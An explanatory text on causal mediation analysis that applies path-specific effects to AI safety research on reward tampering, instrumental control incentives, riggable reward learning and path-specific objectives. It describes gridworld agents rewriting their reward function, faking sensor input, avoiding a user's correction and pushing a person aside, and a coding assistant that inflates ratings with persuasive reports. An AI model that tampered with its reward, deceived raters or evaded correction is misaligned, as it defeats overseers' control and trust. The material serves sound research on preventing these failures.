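The researchers could solve this problem by testing everyone for the disease, applying the formula separately to people with and without it, and then averaging the results. This gives the correct answer, 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 40 = 30 per cent. Robins and Richardson give the general version of this adjustment, for a recorded common cause that smoking does not affect. The researchers could also assign a blood pressure drug at random, which would show that blood pressure makes no difference to the heart.

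### Two models that agree in every experiment

The formula also needs R(1, w) to be independent of W(0). This assumption, called cross-world independence, means that whether someone would have a heart attack as a smoker with a given blood pressure is unrelated to the blood pressure they would have as a non-smoker. Because nobody can both smoke and not smoke during the same three months, the assumption is impossible to verify, even in principle, without other assumptions that are just as problematic (Andrews and Didelez, 2020, *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*).

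A pair of models shows how much depends on it. In both, W(0), W(1) and a hidden trait V are fair coins, each 0 or 1. Non-smokers never have heart attacks, so R(0, w) = 0. Smokers have one exactly when their blood pressure matches the trait, so R(1, w) = 1 if w = V and 0 otherwise. The models differ only in how the coins are related:

- In the unlinked model, all three coins are independent.
- In the linked model, V always equals W(0), and W(1) is independent of both.

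| | Unlinked model | Linked model |
|---|---|---|
| Share with high blood pressure, smoking or not | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Heart attack rate of non-smokers, at either blood pressure | 0 | 0 |
| Heart attack rate of smokers, at either blood pressure | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mean of R(1, W(0)) | 0.5 | 1 |

The first three rows hold whether the researchers observe blood pressure or set it with a drug. In the linked model, a smoker's actual blood pressure, W(1), is unrelated to the trait, so it matches the trait half the time, as does a blood pressure that the researchers choose. But W(0), the blood pressure the same person would have without smoking, always matches the trait. The natural direct effect is therefore 0.5 in the unlinked model and 1 in the linked one, and no experiment on smoking and blood pressure can show which model is true. If the linked model is true, nicotine-free cigarettes would cause twice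 as many heart attacks as ordinary ones, while the mediation formula would predict no change.

Experiments could reveal the kidney disease because it affected both blood pressure and the heart in smokers. The trait V, by contrast, is related to blood pressure only in nonsmokers and affects the heart only in smokers. Andrews and Didelez call such a variable a cross-world confounder.

Realistic examples are hard to think of. Robins and Richardson describe a substance made by the body that lowers blood pressure by binding to receptors in the neck. In smokers, nicotine occupies all these receptors, so the substance has no effect on their blood pressure. The substance can also damage the arteries of the heart, but only with the help of a protein that the arteries produce in response to other chemicals in smoke. Robins and Richardson leave readers to judge how realistic this is. Andrews and Didelez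 suggest a gene that slows people's walking by damaging the knee and also worsens surgical scars. A knee replacement removes the first effect and makes the second possible. They acknowledge that no study has found a gene with exactly these properties.

They also calculated how wrong the mediation formula could be in the knee example, using 327,680 combinations of parameters. When the outcome was a yes-or-no measure of quality of life, the formula's error in the direct effect was at most 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the relative difference was almost 70 per cent. With a continuous measure, the error reached about three standard deviations of the outcome's random variation.

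Pearl's models with independent noise terms rule out cross-world confounders by assumption. Robins and Richardson report the objection that a theory is unscientific if no experiment could refute some of its predictions. They also give the reply that many experiments are possible in principle but unethical or infeasible in practice, so the line between testable and untestable claims is less sharp than the objection suggests. That reply seems right about smoking trials, but it gives no reason to believe that the noise terms are independent.

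### The recanting witness

Experiments cannot identify some path-specific effects, even if the noise terms are independent and the researchers can measure everything. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl worked out which ones in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (2005).

In a small graph, smoking inflames the arteries (A → L), inflammation raises blood pressure (L → W), and inflammation and high blood pressure each cause heart attacks (L → R and W → R). Suppose researchers want the effect of smoking along A → L → R only, with blood pressure as it would be without smoking. Heart attacks must then depend directly on the level of inflammation with smoking, L(1), while blood pressure depends on the level without smoking, L(0). Inflammation is called a recanting witness because it behaves as if the person smoked along one path and as if they did not along the other.

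In general, given the arrows chosen for the effect, a variable other than the action is a recanting witness if it meets three conditions:

- A directed path of chosen arrows leads from the action to the variable.
- A directed path of chosen arrows leads from the variable to the outcome.
- Another directed path leads from the variable to the outcome and includes an arrow that is not chosen.

By the theorem, the effect is not identifiable if there is a recanting witness, even from the results of every possible experiment on the variables in the graph. Those results do identify the effect when there is no recanting witness and the noise terms are independent.

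Experiments cannot determine the effect because it depends on how L(0) and L(1) combine in the same person, and an experiment shows only one of them for each person. Avin and his co-authors prove this with two models that give the same results in every experiment. The version below changes only the labels. It has three equally common types of people, and 1 means inflamed arteries.

| Type | L(0) in both models | L(1) in the mixed model | L(1) in the one-way model |
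|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Second | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Third | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In both models, a third of people would have inflamed arteries if nobody smoked, and two thirds would if everyone did. But in the mixed model smoking causes inflammation in some people and clears it in others, while in the one-way model smoking never clears inflammation.

Suppose blood pressure is high exactly when the arteries are inflamed. People with inflammation or high blood pressure always have a heart attack, and everyone else has one with probability one half. These rates are unrealistically high, but they keep the arithmetic short. To find the effect along A → L → R, we give each person the inflammation L(1) and the blood pressure that L(0) would produce. A person can then avoid a heart attack only if both L(0) and L(1) are 0. Nobody in the mixed model meets this condition, so the heart attack rate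 is 1. In the one-way model, the third type meets it and half of them avoid a heart attack, so the rate is 5/6. The rate without smoking is 2/3 in both models, so the effect is 1/3 in the mixed model and 1/6 in the one-way model.

An extra assumption could determine the rate. It is 5/6 if smoking never clears inflammation, and 8/9 if L(0) and L(1) are independent. Robins and Richardson derive formulas from similar assumptions for a related graph, but they warn against adopting such assumptions just to get an answer, since the data provide no basis for choosing between them.

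The assistant's testing time was also a recanting witness, because the developer wanted its effect through the code but not its direct effect on the rating. A single arrow in the graph can determine whether this kind of problem arises, as a medical example from Avin and colleagues shows. The AIDS drug AZT can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics, and headaches, which patients treat with painkillers. Researchers can identify AZT's effect on survival excluding the path through painkillers, because in this graph headaches affect survival only through painkillers. They cannot identify the effect excluding the path through antibiotics, because pneumonia also affects survival directly.

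### Bounds on the direct effect

One response is to give up on a single number and calculate the range of values that the data allow. Robins and Richardson derive the range for the natural direct effect when A, W and R each have two values. It doesn't require cross-world independence, but it still requires that smoking was randomised and that there is no ordinary hidden common cause of blood pressure and heart attacks. Write p0 and p1 for the shares of non-smokers with normal and high blood pressure, h0 and h1 for the heart attack rates of smokers with normal and high blood pressure, and q for the heart attack rate of non-smokers. Then:

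```
lowest  = max(0, p0 + h0 − 1) + max(0, p1 + h1 − 1) − q
highest = min(p0, h0) + min(p1, h1) − q
```

For the linked and unlinked models, both shares and both smokers' rates are 0.5 and q is 0, so the direct effect could be anything from 0 to 1. This range is correct given the data, but it is useless for deciding whether to sell the new cigarette.

More realistic numbers may not help much. Suppose 10 per cent of non-smokers and 30 per cent of smokers have high blood pressure. Among smokers, 10 per cent of those with normal blood pressure and 30 per cent of those with high blood pressure have heart attacks, compared with 5 per cent of non-smokers. The total effect of smoking is then 11 percentage points, and the mediation formula gives a direct effect of 7. The bounds on the direct effect run from −5 to 15, so they do not show whether it is harmful.

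The bounds narrow when nearly all non-smokers have the same blood pressure. If they all do, both bounds equal the controlled direct effect at that blood pressure. Andrews and Didelez recommend reporting bounds even when they are wide, because the width shows how much a precise estimate depends on assumptions beyond the data.

### Drawing the blood pressure at random

Interventional effects replace the counterfactual with something an experiment could, in principle, carry out. The researchers give each smoker a blood pressure drawn at random from the distribution among non-smokers, rather than the blood pressure that smoker would have had as a non-smoker. The interventional direct effect compares smokers and non-smokers who all receive draws from the non-smokers' distribution. The interventional indirect effect compares smokers given draws from the smokers' distribution with smokers given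 draws from the non-smokers' distribution.

This removes the ambiguity in both earlier examples. In the linked and unlinked models, a random draw matches the trait half the time, so the heart attack rate is 0.5 in both. In the inflammation example, the rate is 8/9 in both models, because a random draw is independent of the person's own L(0).

However, random draws change the question, because they remove the relationship between W(0) and V that makes nicotine-free cigarettes so dangerous in the linked model. Every smoker in that model would have a heart attack if they had their own non-smoking blood pressure, so 0.5 is the wrong answer for nicotine-free cigarettes.

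An interventional indirect effect can also be nonzero when influence passes along the path for nobody. Suppose smoking raises blood pressure in half the population, but blood pressure doesn't affect these people's hearts. In the other half, high blood pressure would cause a heart attack, but smoking leaves blood pressure normal. Nobody has a heart attack, whether they smoke or not. But half the smokers have high blood pressure, so random draws from their distribution give high blood pressure to half of the vulnerable people, who make up a quarter of the population. The interventional indirect effect is therefore 25 percentage points, even though the total effect is zero. A developer who rewarded an agent by such a measure could give it credit for influence it didn't have.

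If the researchers know who is vulnerable, they can make the draws separately within each half of the population, and the false effect disappears. *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects* (2022) discusses criteria for a measure of indirect effects and conditions under which interventional effects meet them, including that the action has separable components. Interventional effects suit some practical questions, such as what would happen if a health programme changed the distribution of blood pressure among smokers. They are less suitable for explaining how smoking causes harm.

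### Splitting the cigarette

Separable effects take the nicotine-free cigarette literally. Robins and Richardson add two variables to the graph: N for nicotine and O for the other components of smoke. Smoking determines both, nicotine affects only blood pressure, and the other components affect the heart without affecting blood pressure:

```
A → N → W → R
A → O → R
```

In the existing data, N and O always equal A, because people inhale either both or neither. Smoking the new cigarette corresponds to the intervention do(N = 0, O = 1). A trial could carry out this intervention, and it involves no nested counterfactual, since nobody has to both smoke and not smoke.

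More surprisingly, the researchers can predict the result from the old trial, even though nobody in it smoked a nicotine-free cigarette:

```
P(r, w | do(N = 0, O = 1)) = P(r | O = 1, w) P(w | N = 0)
                           = P(r | N = 1, O = 1, w) P(w | N = 0, O = 0)
                           = P(r | A = 1, w) P(w | A = 0)
```

The first line follows from the new graph. The second uses the missing arrows, which mean that nicotine makes no difference to the heart once blood pressure is known, and that the other components make no difference to blood pressure. The third holds because N and O equalled A in the trial. Averaging R over this distribution gives the mediation formula again, without assuming cross-world independence.

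But the new graph makes an assumption that plays the same role, which is that blood pressure and heart attacks have no hidden common cause among people who inhale the other components without nicotine. In Robins and Richardson's scenario, the body's own substance would be such a cause. Without nicotine to occupy the receptors in the neck, the substance lowers blood pressure, and the other chemicals in smoke allow it to damage the heart. The original graph is correct for smokers and non-smokers, but the expanded graph is wrong for people who smoke the new cigarette, and nobody could detect this from the old data.

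Separable effects have the advantage that a trial can expose the mistake. In the linked model, the formula predicts that half the smokers of nicotine-free cigarettes will have heart attacks, but a trial would show that all of them do. Until someone runs the trial, the prediction is no more reliable than before.

A trial would also need to change nicotine alone. In randomised trials, people given cigarettes with very little nicotine smoked less than those given ordinary cigarettes, and many also smoked cigarettes from outside the trial. Smoking less also reduces exposure to the other components, so such a trial would not measure the effect of do(N = 0, O = 1).

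Whether the old data can predict the heart attack rate with the new cigarette depends on which components of smoke cause inflammation. Suppose smoking affects inflammation, inflammation affects both blood pressure and the heart, and smoking also affects both directly. People who smoke the new cigarette have the inflammation of non-smokers if only nicotine causes it, and the inflammation of smokers if only the other components do. The old data can predict the heart attack rate in either case, but with different formulas. If nicotine and the other components both contribute, the data cannot predict it, because nobody in the trial had the inflammation that results from one without the other.

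The trial does not measure the natural direct effect in any of these cases. That effect would require a person's inflammation to have one value for the heart and another for blood pressure, but a real cigarette gives each person only one level of inflammation. The trial therefore avoids the recanting witness problem by measuring a different effect, which is arguably more useful to anyone deciding whether to sell the cigarette.

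Some actions have no obvious components to separate. Robins and Richardson imagine that nicotine is the only harmful chemical in cigarettes and acts on identical receptors in the neck, where it raises blood pressure, and in the heart. Removing nicotine from cigarettes would stop both effects. A tiny cage around the cells in the neck could keep nicotine out, but they also assume that the body makes its own nicotine, which the cage would block too. Blocking only the nicotine from cigarettes would require a modified nicotine that behaved normally except that the cage could recognise it. Some researchers would conclude that the direct effect has no meaning here because nobody can carry out the intervention. Others would say that the effect exists but the technology for the intervention has yet to be developed.

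Researchers have begun to use the approach for actions that always occur together. *Addressing an extreme positivity violation to distinguish the causal effects of surgery* (2025) uses separable effects to distinguish the effects of surgery from those of anaesthesia. Surgery and anaesthesia always occur together in its data, as nicotine and the other components of smoke do.

The components of software are often easier to separate than those of a cigarette. If the coding assistant planned plain reports and a separate program wrote persuasive ones for the rater, the average rating would be 8.2 in the original model and 8.0 in its rival. This test could distinguish the two models, provided that the assistant's plan for the report affects the rating only through whether the code works. If the assistant also puts persuasive comments in the code when it plans a persuasive report, replacing the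 report would remove only part of the direct effect.

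## Rocks and diamonds: an agent that can change its reward function

The smoking researchers had to estimate from data how much of an effect ran along each path. The designers of a simulated environment write its functions themselves, so they can skip this step and study which paths an agent has reason to use. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) do this in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* with a gridworld, a board on which an agent moves one tile at a time. The agent's task is to gather diamonds, but it can also change the function that computes its reward.

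### Two routes to a higher reward

The board contains diamonds, rocks and a goal area, and the agent pushes objects by walking into them. At each time step it receives:

```
reward = p_diamond × (diamonds in goal area) + p_rock × (rocks in goal area)
```

The designers intend p_diamond to be +1 and p_rock to be −1, but the program starts with the two values the wrong way round. A user on one of the tiles corrects both values if the agent passes over that tile. Each value also has a tile of its own, and stepping on it switches the value between −1 and +1. The reward at each time step therefore depends both on what is in the goal area and on which reward function is in force:

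| In the goal area | Intended function | Initial function | Both values at +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diamond | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| One rock | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| One of each | 0 | 0 | 2 |

An agent that maximises its total reward sets both values to +1 and then collects rocks as well as diamonds. Everitt and his co-authors call this reward function tampering. Similarly, some versions of a Super Mario game have a bug that lets players run arbitrary code by making particular sequences of moves, and a capable agent could perhaps use it to set its own score.

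The designers assume that the agent will not walk around the user or step on the two value tiles, and tampering means breaking these assumptions. A description of the board is therefore not enough to identify the agent's behaviour as tampering. Someone who didn't know what the tiles stood for would see an agent that had solved an ordinary puzzle.

To draw the diagram, let S_t be the positions of everything on the board at step t, F_t the reward function in force, A_t the agent's action and R_t its reward. The first action can affect later rewards by two kinds of route:

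```
through the state:            A1 → S2 → R2    and    A1 → S2 → S3 → R3
through the reward function:  A1 → F2 → R2    and    A1 → F2 → F3 → R3
```

The designers care about the diamonds, so they want the agent to affect its reward only through the state. In the coding assistant's graph, the single arrow A → R represented all of the report's effects on the rater's judgment. Here the standard of judgment is a separate variable, so we can ask whether the agent has reason to influence it.

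### Instrumental control incentives

An agent has an instrumental control incentive over a variable X when influencing X is a means, open to the agent, of changing its utility. The formal definition in *Agent Incentives*, by Everitt and colleagues, uses a nested counterfactual. Write U for the agent's utility, and U(X(d)) for the utility it would get if X took the value it would have under decision d while everything else followed the agent's actual decision. In the version of the definition that Carey and colleagues give, the incentive exists if, for every optimal policy, there is some situation the agent might face and some alternative decision d such that:

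```
E[U(X(d)) | situation] ≠ E[U | situation]
```

This amounts to a natural indirect effect through X, measured from what an optimal agent does.

The coding assistant has an instrumental control incentive over its code. Its optimal policy is to write persuasive reports every time, which earns a mean rating of 8.4 on easy tasks. If the code were in the state that a plain report would have left it in, the mean would be 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 7 = 8.6. The two means differ, so the condition for the incentive holds. Yet the assistant makes its code worse, because it gains more from persuasion than it loses through the code. An instrumental control incentive therefore means that the agent's decision affects its utility through X, but it doesn't determine in which direction an optimal agent will change X.

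The definition covers only variables the agent can influence. Carey and his co-authors contrast it with an older concept, which covers any variable the agent would benefit from setting by magic. Under the older concept, a chess program always has an incentive to make its opponent resign at once, even if no move would bring this about. The newer definition also excludes side effects. If every optimal policy changes X but X has no influence on the utility, the agent has no instrumental control incentive over X.

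Everitt and his co-authors prove that one can check for these incentives by looking at the graph. A causal influence diagram with a single decision D admits an instrumental control incentive over X if and only if it contains a directed path from D to a utility node that passes through X:

```
D → ... → X → ... → U
```

If no path leads from D to X, the agent's decision does not affect X. If no path leads from X to U, changing X does not affect the utility. In both cases U(X(d)) equals U, so there is no incentive. For any graph that has a path from D to U through X, the proof constructs a model in which the incentive exists.

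A path shows only that the graph admits the incentive, meaning that at least one model with this graph has it. Other models with the same graph may lack it. In the gridworld, F2 lies on the path A1 → F2 → R2, so an incentive to tamper is possible. But if the initial function already gave the maximum reward in every state, the agent would gain nothing by changing it, even though the graph would be the same. A missing path is more informative because it rules out the incentive in every model with the graph. The graph also cannot show how strong an incentive is.

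The criterion works only if the arrows represent true causes. In an appendix, Everitt and colleagues compare pairs of diagrams that give identical probabilities under every policy, and only the fully causal diagram in each pair represents the incentives correctly. The theorem is also limited to a single decision. The gridworld agent makes many, but one can treat the choice of a whole policy as one decision.

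The same test applies to an agent that learns from human feedback. People must see the agent's work to rate it, so their judgment lies on a directed path from the agent's behaviour to its reward. Ward, Everitt and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, point out that giving the rater an AI helper does not remove this path. The helper may make deception harder, but the agent then has an incentive to deceive the helper too.

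### Judging the future by the current reward function

Everitt, Hutter and their co-authors look for designs in which no harmful path through the reward function remains. Most of the designs had appeared in earlier work, and the paper's contribution is to establish which incentives each one removes and under what assumptions. The designs differ in which reward function the agent uses, when it chooses an action at step k, to score the state it expects at a later step t:

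| Design | Function that scores the later state | What an optimal agent does in the gridworld |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | F_t, the one in force at that later step | Sets both values to +1 and gathers everything |
| Current function, planning for changes | F_k, the one in force now | Avoids the user and the value tiles, and gathers rocks |
| Current function, ignoring changes | F_k, the one in force now | Does not avoid the user, leaves the values alone, and gathers diamonds |
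| Direct learning | F*, the one the designers intend | Visits the user as soon as possible, then gathers diamonds |
| Counterfactual | The one that would be in force if the agent had followed a safe policy | Gathers diamonds |

Current-reward-function optimisation goes back to a proposal by Jürgen Schmidhuber for programs that can rewrite their own code. The agent simulates possible futures and scores them all with its current reward function. In the diagram, this replaces the arrow F2 → R2 with F1 → R2. The action A1 comes after F1, so it cannot affect F1.

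However, the reward function may still change between steps, and the agent's aims change with it. An agent might push rocks into the goal area for several steps, then spend the next several pushing them out again. Designers can deal with this inconsistency in two ways, which lead to opposite behaviour in the gridworld.

An agent that plans for changes takes into account that its later actions will serve whatever function is in force at the time. One route through the reward function therefore survives:

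```
A1 → F2 → A2 → S3 → reward for S3, as scored by F1
```

If the user corrects the reward function, the agent will start gathering diamonds, which the initial function scores badly, so the agent avoids the user. It also has no reason to step on the value tiles. The only incentive it may have regarding the function is to preserve it. This is useful when the function is right and the danger is accidental damage, but in the gridworld it keeps a wrong function in place.

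An agent that ignores changes to its reward function chooses its first action as though all its later actions would also serve F1. This removes the arrow F2 → A2 from the diagram it plans with, so F2 has no path to the reward. The agent therefore has no incentive to change the function or protect it. When the user corrects the function, the agent starts planning with the new one.

This second agent succeeds in the gridworld partly because of the layout. The user is next to the agent's starting position, on the way to the objects, so an agent that doesn't avoid the user will get the correction. But it has no reason to seek a correction, so if the user were a few steps off its route, it would walk past and gather rocks. It could also step on a value tile in its way, because an agent with no incentive to influence something can still influence it.

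The absence of an incentive depends on assumptions, each of which corresponds to a missing arrow:

- The reward function is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people or agents could read it, the agent might rewrite it to convince them that it would cooperate.
- The reward function scores states of the world and takes no account of which reward function is in force in them.
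- For the agent that plans for changes, the reward function also carries no information about what will happen next. Otherwise the agent might alter the function to learn something from the user's reaction.

Everitt and his co-authors acknowledge that many real situations will not fully satisfy these assumptions. The training algorithm may also determine which kind of agent a developer gets. The paper cites analyses suggesting that Q-learning, which values an action by the best way of continuing after it, may naturally ignore changes, while some variants of SARSA, a related algorithm that uses the agent's actual next action, may naturally plan for them.

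### Learning the intended function

An agent that ignores changes to its reward function cannot prepare for them, even when it could easily predict that the user is about to correct the function. Direct learning avoids this drawback by having the agent try to maximise the intended reward function, F*. The agent doesn't know F*, but treats what the user says and does as evidence about it. The diagram no longer has a function F_t for the agent to alter, and no arrow leads from the agent's actions to F*.

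The user's data are still open to influence, and they affect the reward through the agent's own later actions:

```
A1 → data → A2 → S3 → R3
```

When every path from a variable to the reward passes through the agent's own actions, the agent's only reason to influence that variable is to make it more informative. The direct learner therefore has an incentive to get better evidence about F*. This requires assumptions like those above, namely that the data is private to the agent, does not enter the reward directly and carries no other information about how the world will develop. In the gridworld, the agent goes straight to the user. If the board also contained a source of advice it knew to be untrustworthy, it would disregard that advice. An incentive to obtain information can still be harmful, since an agent might interrogate people forcefully to find out what they want.

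A larger difficulty is that nobody can show the agent the true value of F*, so the agent cannot learn from experience how the user's data relate to F*, and the designer has to specify this. One suggestion is to assume that users act more or less rationally in pursuing the intended task, but data that the agent has corrupted need not fit such a model. If the model is wrong, the agent may also dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative.

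Counterfactual reward functions avoid the need to specify this relationship. The designer chooses a safe policy, such as going to the user and staying there, and the agent asks which reward function would be in force if it had followed that policy. It then tries to bring about states that this function scores highly:

```
R(S_t under the agent's actual policy, F_t under the safe policy)
```

This is a nested counterfactual of the same kind as R(1, W(0)), with the state in place of the report and the reward function in place of the code. The agent's influence on the state counts but its influence on the reward function does not, so the design is an early example of what the next section calls a path-specific objective. There is no longer an arrow from the actual function F_t to the reward. The actual function can still be evidence about the counterfactual one, and the agent's only remaining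 incentive to change the actual function is to make it better evidence.

To work out the counterfactual, the agent has to learn how users update reward functions, and users must update them the same way in the actual and hypothetical worlds. The result also depends on the safe policy. The agent may ignore a correction if the event that prompted it would not have happened under the safe policy. An agent that ignores changes to its reward function does not have this problem, and Everitt and his co-authors suggest combining the approaches. The agent would learn the intended reward function but ignore possible changes to the learning process, so that a user could switch the learning off if it went wrong.

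### Tampering with the inputs

All these designs assume that the reward function receives accurate information about the world, but an agent might tamper with the function's inputs. For example, a self-driving car with a correct reward function might discover a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, and stop driving.

In the gridworld for this problem, the agent and the reward function both see only four tiles, above and to the right of the agent. The reward is the number of diamonds that appear in the visible part of the goal area. Stepping on a certain tile adds a fake diamond to the view, much as if the agent had taped a small picture to its camera lens. The agent gets the most reward by covering all four visible tiles with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area. The route runs through the camera, C, and the observation, O:

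```
A1 → C2 → O2 → R2
```

The agent also has some reason to keep the camera clear, because it needs to see where it is going. It loses this reason if the reward function has a separate camera.

One solution is to make the reward depend on the whole history of actions and observations. The function could then give reward only if the agent took one step up, took one to the right and stopped, which is the best it can do on this board without changing its reward function. A reward function of this kind exists whenever a fixed policy can reliably do the task. But a designer who knew that policy could program it directly, without using a reward.

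Belief-based rewards, which Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012, are more practical. The agent's predictive model summarises past observations in a belief state and uses it to predict future ones. The reward function reads the belief state instead of the camera. This removes the arrow O2 → R2, so the observation affects the reward only through the agent's beliefs. In the gridworld, the agent sees the board accurately before it tampers, and may do so again later because adding a fifth fake object clears the view. To predict those later observations, the model has to keep track of the real diamonds even while fake ones cover the lens. A reward function that reads this part of the belief state gives no reward for fakes.

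The agent might now tamper with the predictive model. Suppose the model represents 90 per cent confidence in one state of the world as (0.9, 0.1), and a later model represents the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). A fixed reward function would favour the opposite behaviour, although the world had not changed. An agent that plans for such changes may have an incentive to preserve its model, while one that ignores them has no incentive to influence it if the reward function is fixed and the model is private.

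With belief-based rewards, there is still a path from the camera to the reward, now running A1 → C2 → O2 → belief → reward, so the graphical criterion cannot rule out an incentive to tamper with the camera. The case for the design depends instead on the agent's observations sometimes revealing whether it has done the task, and on the reward function interpreting the belief states correctly. If the function misreads some belief states, the agent may gain by getting into them. Everitt and his co-authors leave to future experiments the questions of whether such reward functions are easy to build and whether any of their designs works in practical, large-scale systems.

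### When the agent can choose what it learns

Direct learning assumes that there is an intended function to discover. But people often work out what they want while the agent is already acting, and their answers may depend on whom the agent asks. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this problem with a child who asks a parent which career to pursue and adopts whatever answer the parent gives. The child's reward function gives 10 if the answer is "banker" and 1 if it is "doctor", because it is easier to succeed as a banker.

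A learning process is uninfluenceable if the correct reward function depends only on facts about the environment, so that the agent's actions can reveal it but not alter it. Let h be a complete history of actions and observations, and e a possible environment. The process assigns a probability P(F | h) to each reward function F after each history. It is uninfluenceable if there is some fixed rule P(F | e) that gives the same probabilities:

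```
P(F | h) = Σ_e P(F | e) P(e | h)
```

A weaker requirement is that the agent cannot shift the result on average. A process is unriggable if the expected reward function is the same whatever policy the agent follows, from any point in the episode onwards, and riggable otherwise:

```
expected reward function = Σ_h P(h | policy) Σ_F P(F | h) F
```

Which of these descriptions fits the child depends on what the parents would say:

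| The parents' answers | The learning process |
|---|---|
| They agree, on banker or doctor with equal probability | Uninfluenceable: asking either parent reveals the same fact |
| All four combinations are equally likely | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother would certainly say banker and the father doctor | Riggable: the child chooses a career by choosing whom to ask |

With four equally likely combinations, each parent is as likely to say banker as doctor, so the choice of parent does not affect the average. But no fixed rule fits, because in the environment where the mother would say banker and the father doctor, both answers would have to be correct, since each parent's answer always settles the matter.

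An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. In another of the paper's examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black in a game of chess and sets its reward function to reward a win for that side. Before the toss, the agent can swap the reward functions without swapping the sides, so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins. The process is unriggable because the agent is still equally likely to be rewarded for a white win or a black win. But the agent will make the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

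Riggable processes can lead to even stranger choices. Suppose the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", as before, but asking the mother now reduces the reward by one point under either reward function.

| | Under the banker function | Under the doctor function | Under the function the child then adopts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | 1 |

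Asking the father is better by one point under both functions, but the child asks the mother because that earns it 9 points instead of 1. In the paper's terms, the child sacrifices reward with certainty: it chooses a policy whose outcomes are worse than another policy's under every reward function it could end up with. Armstrong and his co-authors prove that an agent with an unriggable process never does this. They also prove that, for any riggable process, the reward functions can be replaced with others so that the agent does make such a sacrifice, without changing the structure of the learning.

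They then trained agents by Q-learning on a small board with the father one step west, the mother two steps east, money (worth 10 to a banker) to the north and a stethoscope (worth 1 to a doctor) to the south. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1. The standard agent adopts the answer of whichever parent it asks first, and until it asks, its reward function is an equal mixture of the banker and doctor reward functions. The counterfactual agent uses the answer it would have received by going straight to the mother. The table gives the values of the learned policies, taking the mother's answer as correct.

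| The parents' answers | What the standard agent does | Its value by its own reckoning | Its true value | The counterfactual agent's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father and does as he says | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
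| Both banker or both doctor, equally likely | Asks the father and does as he says | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard agent has learned what the mother will say but still has to go and ask her, because her answer counts only once she has given it. The counterfactual agent goes straight to the money. The second row is more worrying because the standard agent avoids asking either parent. Asking would commit it to the doctor function, under which it can earn at most 1, while the money is worth half of 10 as long as it does not ask. In the third row, the standard agent asks the father because he is closer, and it does the wrong thing whenever the parents disagree.

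These results illustrate the failures clearly, but they are weak evidence for the counterfactual design. The mother's answer is correct only because the designers chose a default policy that visits her. If they had chosen one that visits the father, the standard agent would have been right in the third row.

Armstrong and his co-authors show that this construction can make any learning process uninfluenceable. They compare three instructions about a reward function written in an envelope. If the agent is told to maximise the function that somebody wrote there an hour ago, it cannot influence that function. If it is told to maximise the function that will be there in an hour, it can write the function itself. If it is told to maximise the function that would have been there in an hour had nobody switched the agent on, it can still write its own message, but it gains nothing by doing so.

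According to their paper, a learning process that people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable, so designers who want an uninfluenceable one have to settle a great deal in advance. Even in the example of the child, they would need to define "asking" and "parent" precisely enough that the agent could not satisfy the definitions in an unintended way. But developers often involve people in training because they cannot write down what they want beforehand, and they expect to correct the reward function as they find mistakes.

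## A person blocking the path: rewarding only some effects

An agent with no incentive to change its reward function may still have an incentive to change people. A recommender, for example, can get more clicks by making its users' tastes more predictable, and no designer could specify which tastes people should have. Farquhar and colleagues propose the path-specific objective for such cases. It counts the agent's effect on the reward, except for any part that passes through something the designers don't want the agent to exploit.

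In their simplest example, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person is standing on the short way, beside a river, and the agent has three actions:

| Action | If the person is on the path | If the person is in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | Reward 1, and the task ends | Reward 1, and the task ends |
| Take the short way | Nothing happens | Reward 10, and the task ends |
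| Push | The person falls into the river, reward 0 | Nothing happens |

An ordinary agent pushes the person and then takes the short way, for a total reward of 10. The designers could prevent this by adding a penalty above 9 for pushing. A penalty of 11, for example, reduces the plan's total to −1, which makes the long way better. But a penalty works here only because the harm is easy to describe and quantify. The example represents harms that nobody can quantify, so the path-specific agent trains without the penalty, which is used only to check its behaviour afterwards.

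The path-specific objective scores each plan as though the person stayed on the path throughout:

| Plan | Ordinary reward | Reward after the penalty | Path-specific score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long way | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Short way | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Push, then short way | 10 | −1 | 0 |

The score is now calculated as if pushing did not open the short way, so the agent takes the long way. It gets an ordinary reward of 1 instead of the 10 it could have had, as the designers intended.

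A second version of the agent takes a random action 10 per cent of the time, so it sometimes pushes the person into the river by accident. The objective then treats the person being in the river as the new starting point and scores the short way at 10, so the agent takes the short way. This agent averages 1.43 in ordinary reward and 0.9 after penalties. The difference of 0.53 corresponds to a penalty of 11 in about one run in twenty. An agent that kept to the long way after an accident would incur the same penalties without collecting the 10, and would average about 0.5. The path-specific agent would have no reason to pull the person out of the river, because the objective gives no credit for changing the person's position in either direction.

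### Cutting the arrows into the delicate state

The person's position is an example of delicate state, a part of the world that is both subtle (hard to write a reward for) and manipulable (easy to harm by deliberate influence). Farquhar and his co-authors call the rest of the world robust state. Write Z_t for the delicate state at step t, S_t for the robust state, A_t for the action and R_t for the reward. The first action can affect later rewards in several ways, including:

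```
through the robust state:    A0 → S1 → R1
through the delicate state:  A0 → Z1 → R1
through both:                A0 → S1 → Z2 → R2
```

The method removes the arrows that run from the agent's actions and from the robust state into the delicate state. If it removed only the arrows from the actions, the agent could still move the person indirectly, perhaps by greasing the path. The arrows out of the delicate state remain, so the agent still takes the person's position into account when it plans. The new graph has no directed path from the agent's actions to the delicate state, so the agent has no instrumental control incentive over that state.

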